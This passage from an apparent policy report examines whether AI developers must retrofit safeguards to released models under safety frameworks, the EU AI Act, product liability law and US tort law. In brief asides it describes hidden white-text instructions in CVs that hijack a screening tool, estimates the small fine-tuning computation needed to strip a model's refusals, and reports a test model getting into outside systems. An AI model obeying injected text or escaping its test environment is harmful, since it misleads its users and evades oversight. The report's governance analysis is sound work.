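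Anthropic says it retires models to free up computing capacity for new ones. It accepts that this has drawbacks, including for researchers who want to compare old and new models, and has promised to preserve the weights. It hopes to make past models available again one day. If it does, it will have to decide whether to bring them back with their original safeguards or current ones.

### What safety frameworks promise

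Several developers publish frameworks that explain how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all twelve included protections for deployed models. The frameworks are usually more exact about what must happen before a release than after it.

Google DeepMind promises to apply a definite test before releasing a new model, but for an existing model it promises a process of review. Under the version of its framework described by Google DeepMind (2025), the company writes a safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability, and releases the model generally only if a governance body approves the case. After that, it promises to keep reviewing and updating the safety case and the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*,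 which describes the current framework, adds that the company will look for dangerous abilities "throughout the model lifecycle".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on safeguards for future models more capable than existing ones. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet new laws, also applies the company's process for assessing and reducing risk to models it has already released. OpenAI's promises may soon change again. In August 2026, it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

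An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came closer to a duty to retrofit. Anthropic promised that if it found that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and could not add them immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until it could. This would have covered a model already in use that turned out to be more dangerous than Anthropic had thought, but it would not have required Anthropic to give an old model a better safeguard just because one had become available.

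Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI, a research organisation, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these should appear every three to six months. That is a demanding schedule, given that a nuclear operator may go ten years between full reviews. Anthropic also sets goals for better safeguards, but describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it will not keep.

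These frameworks would probably not have required the GPT-4o rollback or the limits on Grok, because they mainly cover catastrophic harms, such as those from weapons and major cyberattacks. Both developers acted after public complaints about more ordinary harms.

Developers have nevertheless adopted much of the 2023 list. Anthropic filters answers and exempts some organisations it has vetted, and xAI restricted a feature and, for a time, relied on limiting who could use it. OpenAI is gradually closing its self-service fine-tuning, although it has not presented this as a safety measure. O'Brien, Ee and Williams also wanted developers, governments and standards bodies to agree on a common approach to restricting models after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up, called for developers to set thresholds for acting and to monitor their models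 continuously. So far, the companies have mostly written their own rules. None of the promises described here obliges a developer to add a new safeguard to an old model just because doing so would be cheap.

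## What does the law require for models already on the market?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sometimes requires a company to add a safeguard to an AI product it has already released. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, changing several of the rules for older products.

Under the Act, a model is the trained set of weights, while a system is a finished product built on one or more models, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. A company "places on the market" a model or system when it first supplies it in the EU, whether for money or free of charge.

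| Already on the market | What the Act requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Nothing new unless the design changes significantly | None, except 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities |
| General-purpose models from before 2 August 2025 | Documents about the model and its training data, plus control of serious risks for the most capable models | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems from before 2 August 2026 that generate text, images, audio or video | Machine-readable marks on what they generate | 2 December 2026 |
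| Systems that can make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Reasonable safeguards and correction of reported misuse | 2 December 2026, though it is unclear how far this covers earlier releases |

### High-risk systems can stay as they are

High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The EU AI Act's requirements for them start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In 2026, lawmakers postponed both dates because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

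A system that is on the market before the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells one copy before then can keep selling identical copies without additional obligations. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2035 without ever having met the requirements. The postponement widened this exemption, since under the original timetable any such tool launched after 2 August 2026 would have had to comply.

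HSE expects operators of old plant to compare it with current good practice, but the EU exemption does not require a similar comparison for old AI systems. The exemption may even discourage improvements, because a company that redesigns an old system to make it safer could lose the exemption and have to meet all the requirements at once.

### General-purpose models have until August 2027

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and could affect the whole EU market. The developer must also test such a model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from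 theft.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of earlier models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat later work by the same developer, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer can therefore improve the safeguards on an earlier model and keep the 2027 deadline.

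The guidelines also contain a concession that is easy to misread. Developers of these older models are "not required to conduct retraining or unlearning" in three situations:

- it is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is not available; or
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

A developer that relies on the concession must disclose and justify doing so in its copyright policy and its summary of the training data. Those documents cover where the data came from, so the concession seems intended for a developer that, for example, trained on copyrighted books years ago and cannot now remove them. It gives a developer little support for not training an old model to refuse dangerous requests, and none for not adding a classifier.

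The wording was added late. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the consultation draft recognised that developers of older models would face challenges, but the final version stated more explicitly what they need not do. "Disproportionate" is also an easier standard to meet than the gross disproportion that British law requires. The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them.

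A developer of an old model might also avoid the safety duties by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Systemic risk depends on abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. When it assesses the developer's argument, the Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A leading model from early 2025 would be weak compared with those of 2027, but it would be just as useful to somebody making a weapon as when it was released. The developer has to supply evidence for its argument, and the Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

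Few hosted models from before August 2025 are likely to last until the deadline, because developers retire them quickly. The deadline will probably matter more for open-weight models, because people can keep using them for years. If an open-weight model has a free and open-source licence and no systemic risk, its developer mainly needs the copyright policy and the training summary, neither of which makes the model safer.

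### Marking what older systems generate

Article 50(2) of the Act requires systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. New systems have had to do this since 2 August 2026. Companies with older systems got until 2 December to adapt without disrupting the market.

This is a retrofit requirement with no exemption for old designs, and the timetable is short. British railways, by comparison, had about four years to fit TPWS, the device that stops trains at red signals. But companies had plenty of warning, because the duty was already in the 2024 Act. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling when the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

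The company behind a hosted image generator can add a mark to every picture before the user receives it. Open-weight models often rely on separate software to add the mark, and users can delete that software. The Act requires marking to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account, so the developer of an open-weight model may be able to comply with a mark that a determined user can remove.

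### The ban on sexual deepfakes

Since 2 December the Act has also banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, often called "nudification" apps. It also covers a general-purpose image generator if users can produce such material in a foreseeable and repeatable way without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

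*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to mark content is €15 million or 3% of turnover, again whichever is higher.

Recital 12 of the 2026 regulation explains what counts as an adequate safeguard. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties. This one lists measures including cleaning training data, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

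The "state of the art" advances as technology improves, much like relevant good practice in British safety law. It may advance faster, because one company's much better filter could raise the standard for others before a regulator recognises it. Companies can still argue that a measure is not "reasonable for the specific AI system", presumably including on grounds of cost. Neither the ban nor the recital mentions gross disproportion.

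Under the recital, if someone observes or reports a way around the safeguards after release, the company should also take adequate corrective measures, provided they are reasonable for the system. This is probably the closest that EU AI law comes to a general duty to retrofit, although it covers only one kind of harm. In January 2026, xAI took several days to move from a paywall to stronger limits on Grok's editing of photographs. If the ban had been in force, the first reports would have given xAI a legal reason to act.

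What is reasonable depends partly on how the company released the system, and the recital gives open-source release as an example. If users discover a phrase that gets past an image generator's filter, a company that published the weights can release a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but requiring the company to fix copies on other people's computers would be unreasonable.

A company could publish its weights so that it has less to correct later. The prevention requirements make this harder, because safeguards must account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. Deleting a separate filter may take only a few keystrokes, so a developer of open weights may need to build protection into the model from the start, for instance by removing sexual images or pictures of children from the training data.

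Companies have had to comply with the ban before knowing exactly how the Commission will interpret it. The Commission's consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi complained in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the ban and added it through the wrong process, when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions.

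### Does the ban reach weights published earlier?

The ban applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Read literally, it seems not to cover a developer that published its weights in 2024. The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* supply in the EU, which for that developer happened two years before the ban began. Legal systems also generally avoid punishing conduct that was lawful at the time. In addition, lawmakers wrote an explicit rule for older systems into the marking requirement but not into the ban.

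There are good arguments on the other side. In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), written for the Act's earlier bans, the European Commission interprets those bans as applying in principle to all AI systems, whenever they came onto the market. The 2026 regulation's exemption for old high-risk systems likewise does not cover the bans. The duty to correct reported misuse would also achieve very little if a company's responsibility ended on the day of release.

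Another argument is that each download of a model counts as a separate supply. EU product law normally treats each individual item as separately placed on the market, so two units of the same product can have different dates. EU lawmakers made an exception for old high-risk systems, where one early sale protects all later copies of the same model, but they made no such exception for the ban. If the normal rule applies to downloads, a developer that still offers its old weights in December 2026 is placing new copies on the market.

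Developers of open weights have a further defence. The ban covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only a component until other parts, such as a user interface, are added. The ban might therefore not cover a file of weights alone, but it would cover a download that includes a working image generator. Someone who builds a nudification app today on weights from 2022 is supplying a new system and cannot use the model's age as a defence.

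The ban very likely covers hosted generators that are still running, whatever their age. It probably also covers old open-weight systems that their developers still offer for download, though courts have yet to decide this. It seems much less likely that a developer breaks the ban merely because people still have copies they downloaded before December 2026.

The ban on use only partly closes this gap. It covers organisations and professionals who use a system to make the prohibited material, but the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Criminal law may still apply to someone who makes such images at home.

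### Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

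Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and turn any promises made there into binding commitments.

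According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies about compliance, and expects these to intensify.

The AI Office now supervises most finished AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, along with AI built into the largest online platforms. Grok on X appears to fall into both categories. The AI Office can order a company to comply within a reasonable period and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. It also has the powers of a product safety regulator, including the power to order a system withdrawn or recalled and, as a last resort against a serious risk, to have listings removed from websites.

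National authorities supervise most other systems. If a system presents a risk and breaks the EU AI Act, the authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation takes a similar position on nuclear plants.

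The Act defines recall as any measure that *aims* to get a system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. It does not define recall separately for models. If the Commission ordered a developer to recall open weights, the developer could probably comply by removing its downloads, publishing a warning and asking people to delete their copies, even if some copies remained.

### Duties under the Code of Practice

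The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they are doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which had released some of the best-known open-weight models, declined to sign. The European Commission expects developers that have not signed to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's.

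Under the safety chapter, developers monitor a model after its release and give independent researchers access to it for testing. They also send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe this explanation no longer holds, for example because new tools have made the model more capable or a serious incident has occurred.

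If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must respond, and the Code's options include better safeguards, restrictions on supply, withdrawal and recall. It also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights;
- ten days for a death; and
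- fifteen days for other serious harm, such as an injury.

Developers also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. An older model loses this regular check once it is no longer among the developer's most capable, even if far more people use it than the newer ones. The developer still has to respond to signs of trouble, but doesn't have to check every six months whether the older model's safeguards are out of date.

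The Code does not require a developer to adopt a new safeguard just because it is better. If the risk was acceptable before somebody invented a stronger classifier, it is normally still acceptable afterwards. ALARP is stricter because it can require further reduction of a risk that is already tolerable.

### Liability for missing updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a financial reason to keep products safe. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

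A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under Article 11 of the directive, it loses this defence if the defect results from a lack of software updates "necessary to maintain safety" and the product was still within its control. A product counts as within the manufacturer's control if, among other things, the manufacturer can supply updates.

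Suppose a company sells access to a medical chatbot, and six months after launch doctors discover that a common way of phrasing a question makes it recommend a fatal dose. The company has a fix but does not install it, and a patient dies. The company could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody knew of the problem at launch. It might have a defence if the fault had been impossible to discover with the scientific knowledge available, but the directive applies that test to the whole time the chatbot was under the company's control, and the company knew about the fault before the patient died.

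According to its introduction, the directive does not itself oblige anyone to supply updates. Under Article 7, a product is not defective solely because a better version or update exists. An injured person must show that the product, without the update, was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A regulator's recall counts as evidence on that question.

A developer's liability for open weights depends largely on whether it could have supplied an update. A developer that knew of a dangerous fault and never published a corrected version might be liable. The directive's introduction suggests that the developer would not be liable if it published a corrected version and the user failed to install it. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers weights that a company gives away to attract customers for its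 paid services, or whether a court would treat a bare file of weights as software.

Models from before the cut-off generally stay under the old 1985 directive, which has no rule on missing updates and was never clear about software. The new directive will therefore do little at first to make developers upgrade models already in use.

### American law after a sale

In the United States, the question is mainly one for state courts. Many of them follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. Section 10 makes a seller liable for failing to warn customers about a danger after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. Four conditions must hold:

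- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk;
- the warning can reach them and they can act on it; and
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The developer of a hosted model could meet the second and third conditions by messaging its account holders. A developer of open weights usually has no list of the people who downloaded them or got copies from somebody else, though it could post a warning on the download page. But a warning won't stop a user who wants to cause harm, and the potential victims are often people nobody can identify beforehand.

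Section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall, or if the seller voluntarily undertakes one and does it carelessly. The drafters feared that requiring a recall after every safety improvement would impose enormous costs on manufacturers.

In *Ostendorf v. Clark Equipment Co.* (2003), the Kentucky Supreme Court refused to recognise a duty to retrofit a product that was not defective when sold. Clark had made a forklift without a device to hold the driver in place, and later offered such a device to owners of its older machines. A driver injured on a forklift without one argued that Clark should have retrofitted it. Kansas's highest court had reached a similar view in *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich* (1993), where it accepted a duty to warn after a sale but left recalls and retrofits to regulators and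 lawmakers.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, is more demanding. Its standard jury instructions allow jurors to find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or retrofit a product if it learned of the danger after the sale and a reasonable manufacturer would have acted. A developer that left a cheap, effective classifier switched off on an old model could have difficulty defending itself under that test.

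Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

American recall rules assume that the seller has handed over the product and cannot easily reach it again. That describes open weights fairly well, but the developer of a hosted model never hands it over. Someone harmed by an old hosted model could therefore argue that the developer was careless in running it on the day of the harm, without relying on any duty that arises after a sale.

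## When does an update create a new product?

Product safety laws often treat a heavily altered product as a new one. Otherwise a company could replace everything inside an old product, keep its name and never have to meet newer standards. But the rule can also discourage companies from making an old product safer if the change would end its exemption.

Suppose a company launches a tool for sorting job applications in November 2027, just before the EU AI Act's requirements for such tools take effect. A year later, applicants start hiding white text in their CVs that instructs the software to rank them first. A filter to catch this would cost €20,000 and prevent €100,000 of harm. But if installing it also obliged the company to bring the whole tool up to current standards, for another €300,000, the total cost would be more than three times the filter's benefit. The extra money would buy other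 protections too, but the company might well decide not to install the filter.

### The tests compared

| Law | What counts as a new or substantially changed product | Treatment of safety updates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems already assessed | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Exempt if the company planned them in its first assessment |
| AI Act, high-risk systems exempt because of their age | A significant change in design | No stated exception |
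| AI Act guidelines, general-purpose models that another company modifies | A modification that uses more than one-third of the original training computation | No stated exception, but few updates are that large |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A change that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose | Security updates generally do not count |
| Product Liability Directive | Whatever safety law treats as substantial or, if that law has no test, an unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type that also changes or increases the danger | An update that only reduces danger fails the directive's own test |
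| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A "substantially modified" frontier model | No stated exception |

Under the new Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's product and then supplies it can be liable as if it had made the product. A substantial update also counts as a new supply on the day of the change, so it could bring an older product under the directive.

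The American laws require much less. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It does not define "substantially modified", but the largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. New York lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Writing a report takes little work compared with training a frontier model, so neither law gives a developer much reason to hold back a safeguard.

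### Two phrases in the AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording. A "substantial modification" is a change that the company did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, which shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the company assessed it. After such a change, the company has to assess the system again.

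Systems that are exempt because of their age lose the exemption after "significant changes in their designs". An introductory passage in the original Act describes such changes as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The comparison helps but is awkward, because an exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment. Its developer would then have no earlier plan to cite, and a regulator could regard every later change as unplanned.

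The law firm COBALT points out that the 2026 amendments do not explain how large a design change must be to trigger full compliance. The European Union's introduction to the amendments is not quite consistent. It allows a company to keep selling an old system while the design "remains unchanged", but requires full compliance only after a "significant change". Adding a small filter might change the design without being a "significant change". The introduction makes no exception for changes that improve safety.

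*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists changes that might alter a system's risks enough to matter, including reconfiguring filters, replacing guardrails, changing safety thresholds and unlearning. The list covers many of the safeguards that a developer might want to retrofit. Schnurr argues only that regulators should explain when such changes are substantial, not that all of them are.

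The word "affected" is part of the difficulty, since an improvement affects compliance too. General EU guidance on product rules, which Schnurr summarises, is more helpful. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. Under the guidance, software updates count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The company with the CV filter could reasonably argue that it had only reduced a risk, but it would have no clear rule to cite.

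A bigger upgrade would be harder to defend as an update to the same product. Many AI products use another company's general-purpose model, and the easiest way to get better safeguards may be to switch to that model's successor. Schnurr gives the example of a recruitment tool whose supplier switches models in this way, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. Whether the switch counts as a substantial modification depends largely on whether the supplier anticipated it in the first assessment.

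The customer can face the same problem. A retailer that buys the recruitment tool and makes a substantial modification to it becomes the provider, with the provider's duties. The retailer might therefore hesitate to add its own filter, even if the supplier has refused to add one.

### Why one-third of the training computation is a poor guide to safety

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a numerical test for when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself. This happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into the original. The company then has to document only its own changes and new training data. The test does not normally apply to later training by the original developer.

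Take a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which another company fine-tunes with 10²³. The share is

10²³ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.0033, or about 0.3%.

The company would have to use 100 times as much computation to reach one-third. Yet 0.3% could be enough to remove the model's refusals, add new ones or improve its written Welsh, and the result of the test would be the same in all three cases. The model is also well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 would not cover it either.

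Removing refusals may take far less than 10²³ operations. Training uses roughly six operations for each weight and each token. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights, and somebody trains it ten times over on 100 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each. That is a million tokens in all, which requires

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

This is about one fifty-millionth of the original computation. Any computation threshold low enough to cover it would also cover practically every company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work.

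A safety improvement, however, might use enough computation to count as a new product. Lee, Foote and colleagues' method for making unlearning harder to reverse took 60–80% of the computation needed to train a replacement model. An outside company that applied this method to an open-weight model could become its provider, whereas a company that removed the model's refusals would not.

The Commission still had good reasons to use computation as its measure. A company can estimate it before starting work, and nobody has to agree on which dangerous questions to ask the model. A low threshold would also burden thousands of small businesses whose changes are harmless. According to Schnurr, the guidelines are concerned with significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and computation is a convenient substitute for measuring these. The Commission also says it will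 always need to consider individual cases.

A regulator could also require anyone who releases a modified version of a highly capable model to run the same set of dangerous requests through the original and the new version, and to report any large fall in refusals. This would cost far less than a full assessment. It would miss dangers that the requests did not cover, and people who removed refusals on purpose would probably not report doing so, but it would catch companies that had weakened a safeguard by accident.

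### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

EU cybersecurity law addresses safety improvements much more directly. The introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act treats security updates as generally not being substantial modifications, because their main purpose is to reduce risk. The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026 applies this even when an update restricts some of a product's functions to fix a vulnerability.

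The test depends on risk, not the size of the change. In one of the draft's examples, a manufacturer adds a "remember me" button so that users don't have to log in each time. The feature is small, but it stores login tokens that a thief could steal. If the manufacturer had not considered that risk in its original assessment, the change is substantial. In another, a messaging app gains group chats and moderation tools. This change is much larger but not substantial, because the manufacturer had already assessed it.

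The Commission approved a final version on 27 July 2026 and tightened the exception. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says a security update can still be substantial if it creates or increases a risk the manufacturer had not foreseen, for instance by materially changing where data goes or opening a new external connection.

That distinction would matter for AI safeguards. For example, if a phone app runs a language model entirely on the phone, adding a filter that runs there too would probably be a routine update. If the developer instead sent every request to its own computers for checking, people's private questions would leave their phones for the first time, and the update might well be substantial.

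The Act's introduction, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), also requires the same assessment of a new feature whether a company releases it separately or together with a security fix.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that, under the final guidance, a manufacturer need not bring an entire product into compliance if it substantially modifies one that was already on the market when the main rules start in December 2027. *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, adds that only the modified part must comply. The coalition had warned that one security update might otherwise bring a whole old product under the Act. It had also feared that every small fix would restart the five-year support period, but the Commission clarified that this does not happen automatically.

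The guidance is also relevant to old open-weight models. Orrick reports that, under it, a later download of the same software version is not a new placing on the market, although a version with different components or functions may be a separate product. If courts read the AI Act the same way, this would weaken the argument that each new download of old weights is a new supply. However, the guidance covers only the Cyber Resilience Act, which has a different purpose from the AI Act.

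The guidance is not binding. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the Commission will formally adopt it only when every language version is ready. Since the Act does not cover many hosted chatbots, its exception for security updates is more useful as a model for AI law than as a protection for AI developers.

### Changes approved in advance

A company can avoid some of the uncertainty by describing future updates before it releases a product. The AI Act excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in its first conformity assessment. Article 43 applies this to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

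The company with the recruitment tool could have planned to retrain its filters every month on newly discovered tricks. Its plan might allow each new filter only if it wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of honest CVs, overall and in each group of applicants that the company tested. The company would need to predict that people would try to trick the tool and set out how it would respond, but it would not need to predict that they would use white text.

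The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It still has to apply for changes outside the plan that would normally need approval.

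In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to guide medical staff as they move an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI medical software, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan to incorporate future modifications.

The FDA reviews the plan for later changes before the product goes on sale, but under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, carry out their own conformity assessments. For these products, a change "approved in advance" may be one that only the company has approved. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A very broad plan could make almost any later change look routine, so a regulator should expect specific test results and limits.

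A good plan can still miss effects on other products. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. Two other systems use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide when to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. The first system's supplier updates it under an agreed plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the other systems' suppliers had tested them with the old estimates, so the warnings may become less reliable even though the software that produces them hasn't changed.

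Advance plans also do little for the systems most likely to need a retrofit. If a system came onto the market before the requirements began, its provider did not have to do the assessment that would have included the plan.

### Do these rules really deter safety upgrades?

The fear is easier to document than its effect on companies. The Cybersecurity Coalition raised it about old software in April 2026, and the Commission changed its guidance in response. Schnurr raises it about AI and urges the Commission not to define substantial modification so broadly that companies avoid improving their systems. Both have links to businesses that would benefit from lighter rules. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

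No company has yet had to choose between a safety upgrade and its exemption under the AI Act, because the high-risk requirements do not begin until December 2027. Only design changes after the relevant start date can end the exemption, so companies have a reason to install safeguards before then. Once the requirements begin, companies have a reason to avoid safeguards that would end the exemption, and that reason becomes stronger as the old system falls further behind the standards it would have to meet.

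The problem mainly affects private companies with old high-risk products, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring. It does not arise when the original developer of a general-purpose model adds a classifier or further safety training, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway.

A new assessment may also cost less than companies fear. According to the general EU guidance that Schnurr cites, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. A company whose system has already passed an assessment can therefore reuse those test results, but the owner of an exempt system may have none to reuse.

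Even testing a safeguard could raise the question of whether an update creates a new product. Companies often test an update by giving it to a random selection of users and comparing the results. Schnurr warns that a regulator could treat such a test either as research or as deployment of the modified system. If the change is substantial, the company might need a new assessment before it knows whether the safeguard works.

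In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines could remove much of the deterrent to adding safeguards by stating that a change made solely to reduce risk does not normally end an old system's exemption. They could not override the Act, but its wording seems loose enough to allow that reading.

### What an exception for safety updates could hide

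A company might call almost any update a safety measure. For example, a filter added to a CV-screening tool to catch dishonest applications could wrongly flag unusual formatting as hidden instructions and reject applicants who had used translation software or a screen reader. The tool would be harder to cheat but could also become discriminatory. If the law automatically exempted safety updates, the company might never test for that discrimination.

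Small updates can also add up. A company might adjust a threshold in January, retrain a filter in March and give the system access to a new data source in June. By the end of the year, the product could behave quite differently from the version that was assessed. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden. The check would work much like a nuclear plant's periodic safety review.

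The Cyber Resilience Act offers a reasonable compromise. An AI safety update would be exempt only if it left the product's purpose unchanged and created no significant new risk. If it created such a risk, the company would have to bring only the modified part up to current standards. For the CV filter, the company would have to check how often it rejected honest applicants and whether it treated some groups worse than others, but would not have to reassess the rest of the recruitment tool.

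Testing only the modified part of a system works well for a separate classifier, because the company can test it on its own and remove it if it fails. It works less well for further training, which may modify the entire model. A company that retrains an old model to refuse more requests should therefore have to test much more of the model's behaviour than one that puts a filter in front of it.

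## Must a developer upgrade, restrict or withdraw a hosted model?

The EU AI Act and developers' own safety frameworks rarely require a developer to add a better safeguard to an old hosted model just because one exists. British safety law would be stricter if it covered AI models, because the developer would have to justify leaving the safeguard out.

HSE gives four reasons why an old plant may lawfully stay riskier than a new one. A safety measure may not fit, retrofitting it may cost too much, installing it may be dangerous, or the plant may be about to close. These reasons are much weaker for the developer of a hosted model than for the owner of a chemical works.

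### HSE's four reasons applied to hosted models

Developers can add most safeguards, such as classifiers, account checks and usage limits, to almost any model they host. The main exception is better filtering of the training data, which would require training a new model. Even then, HSE would expect the developer to look for a partial alternative.

Retrofitting a classifier also tends to be cheap if the developer already uses one on its newest model, because it only has to adjust the threshold for the older model, retrain any probe and test the result. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows a duty-holder to count only the costs necessary for the measure. Under that rule, a developer could not count the cost of a custom-built system if its existing one would do.

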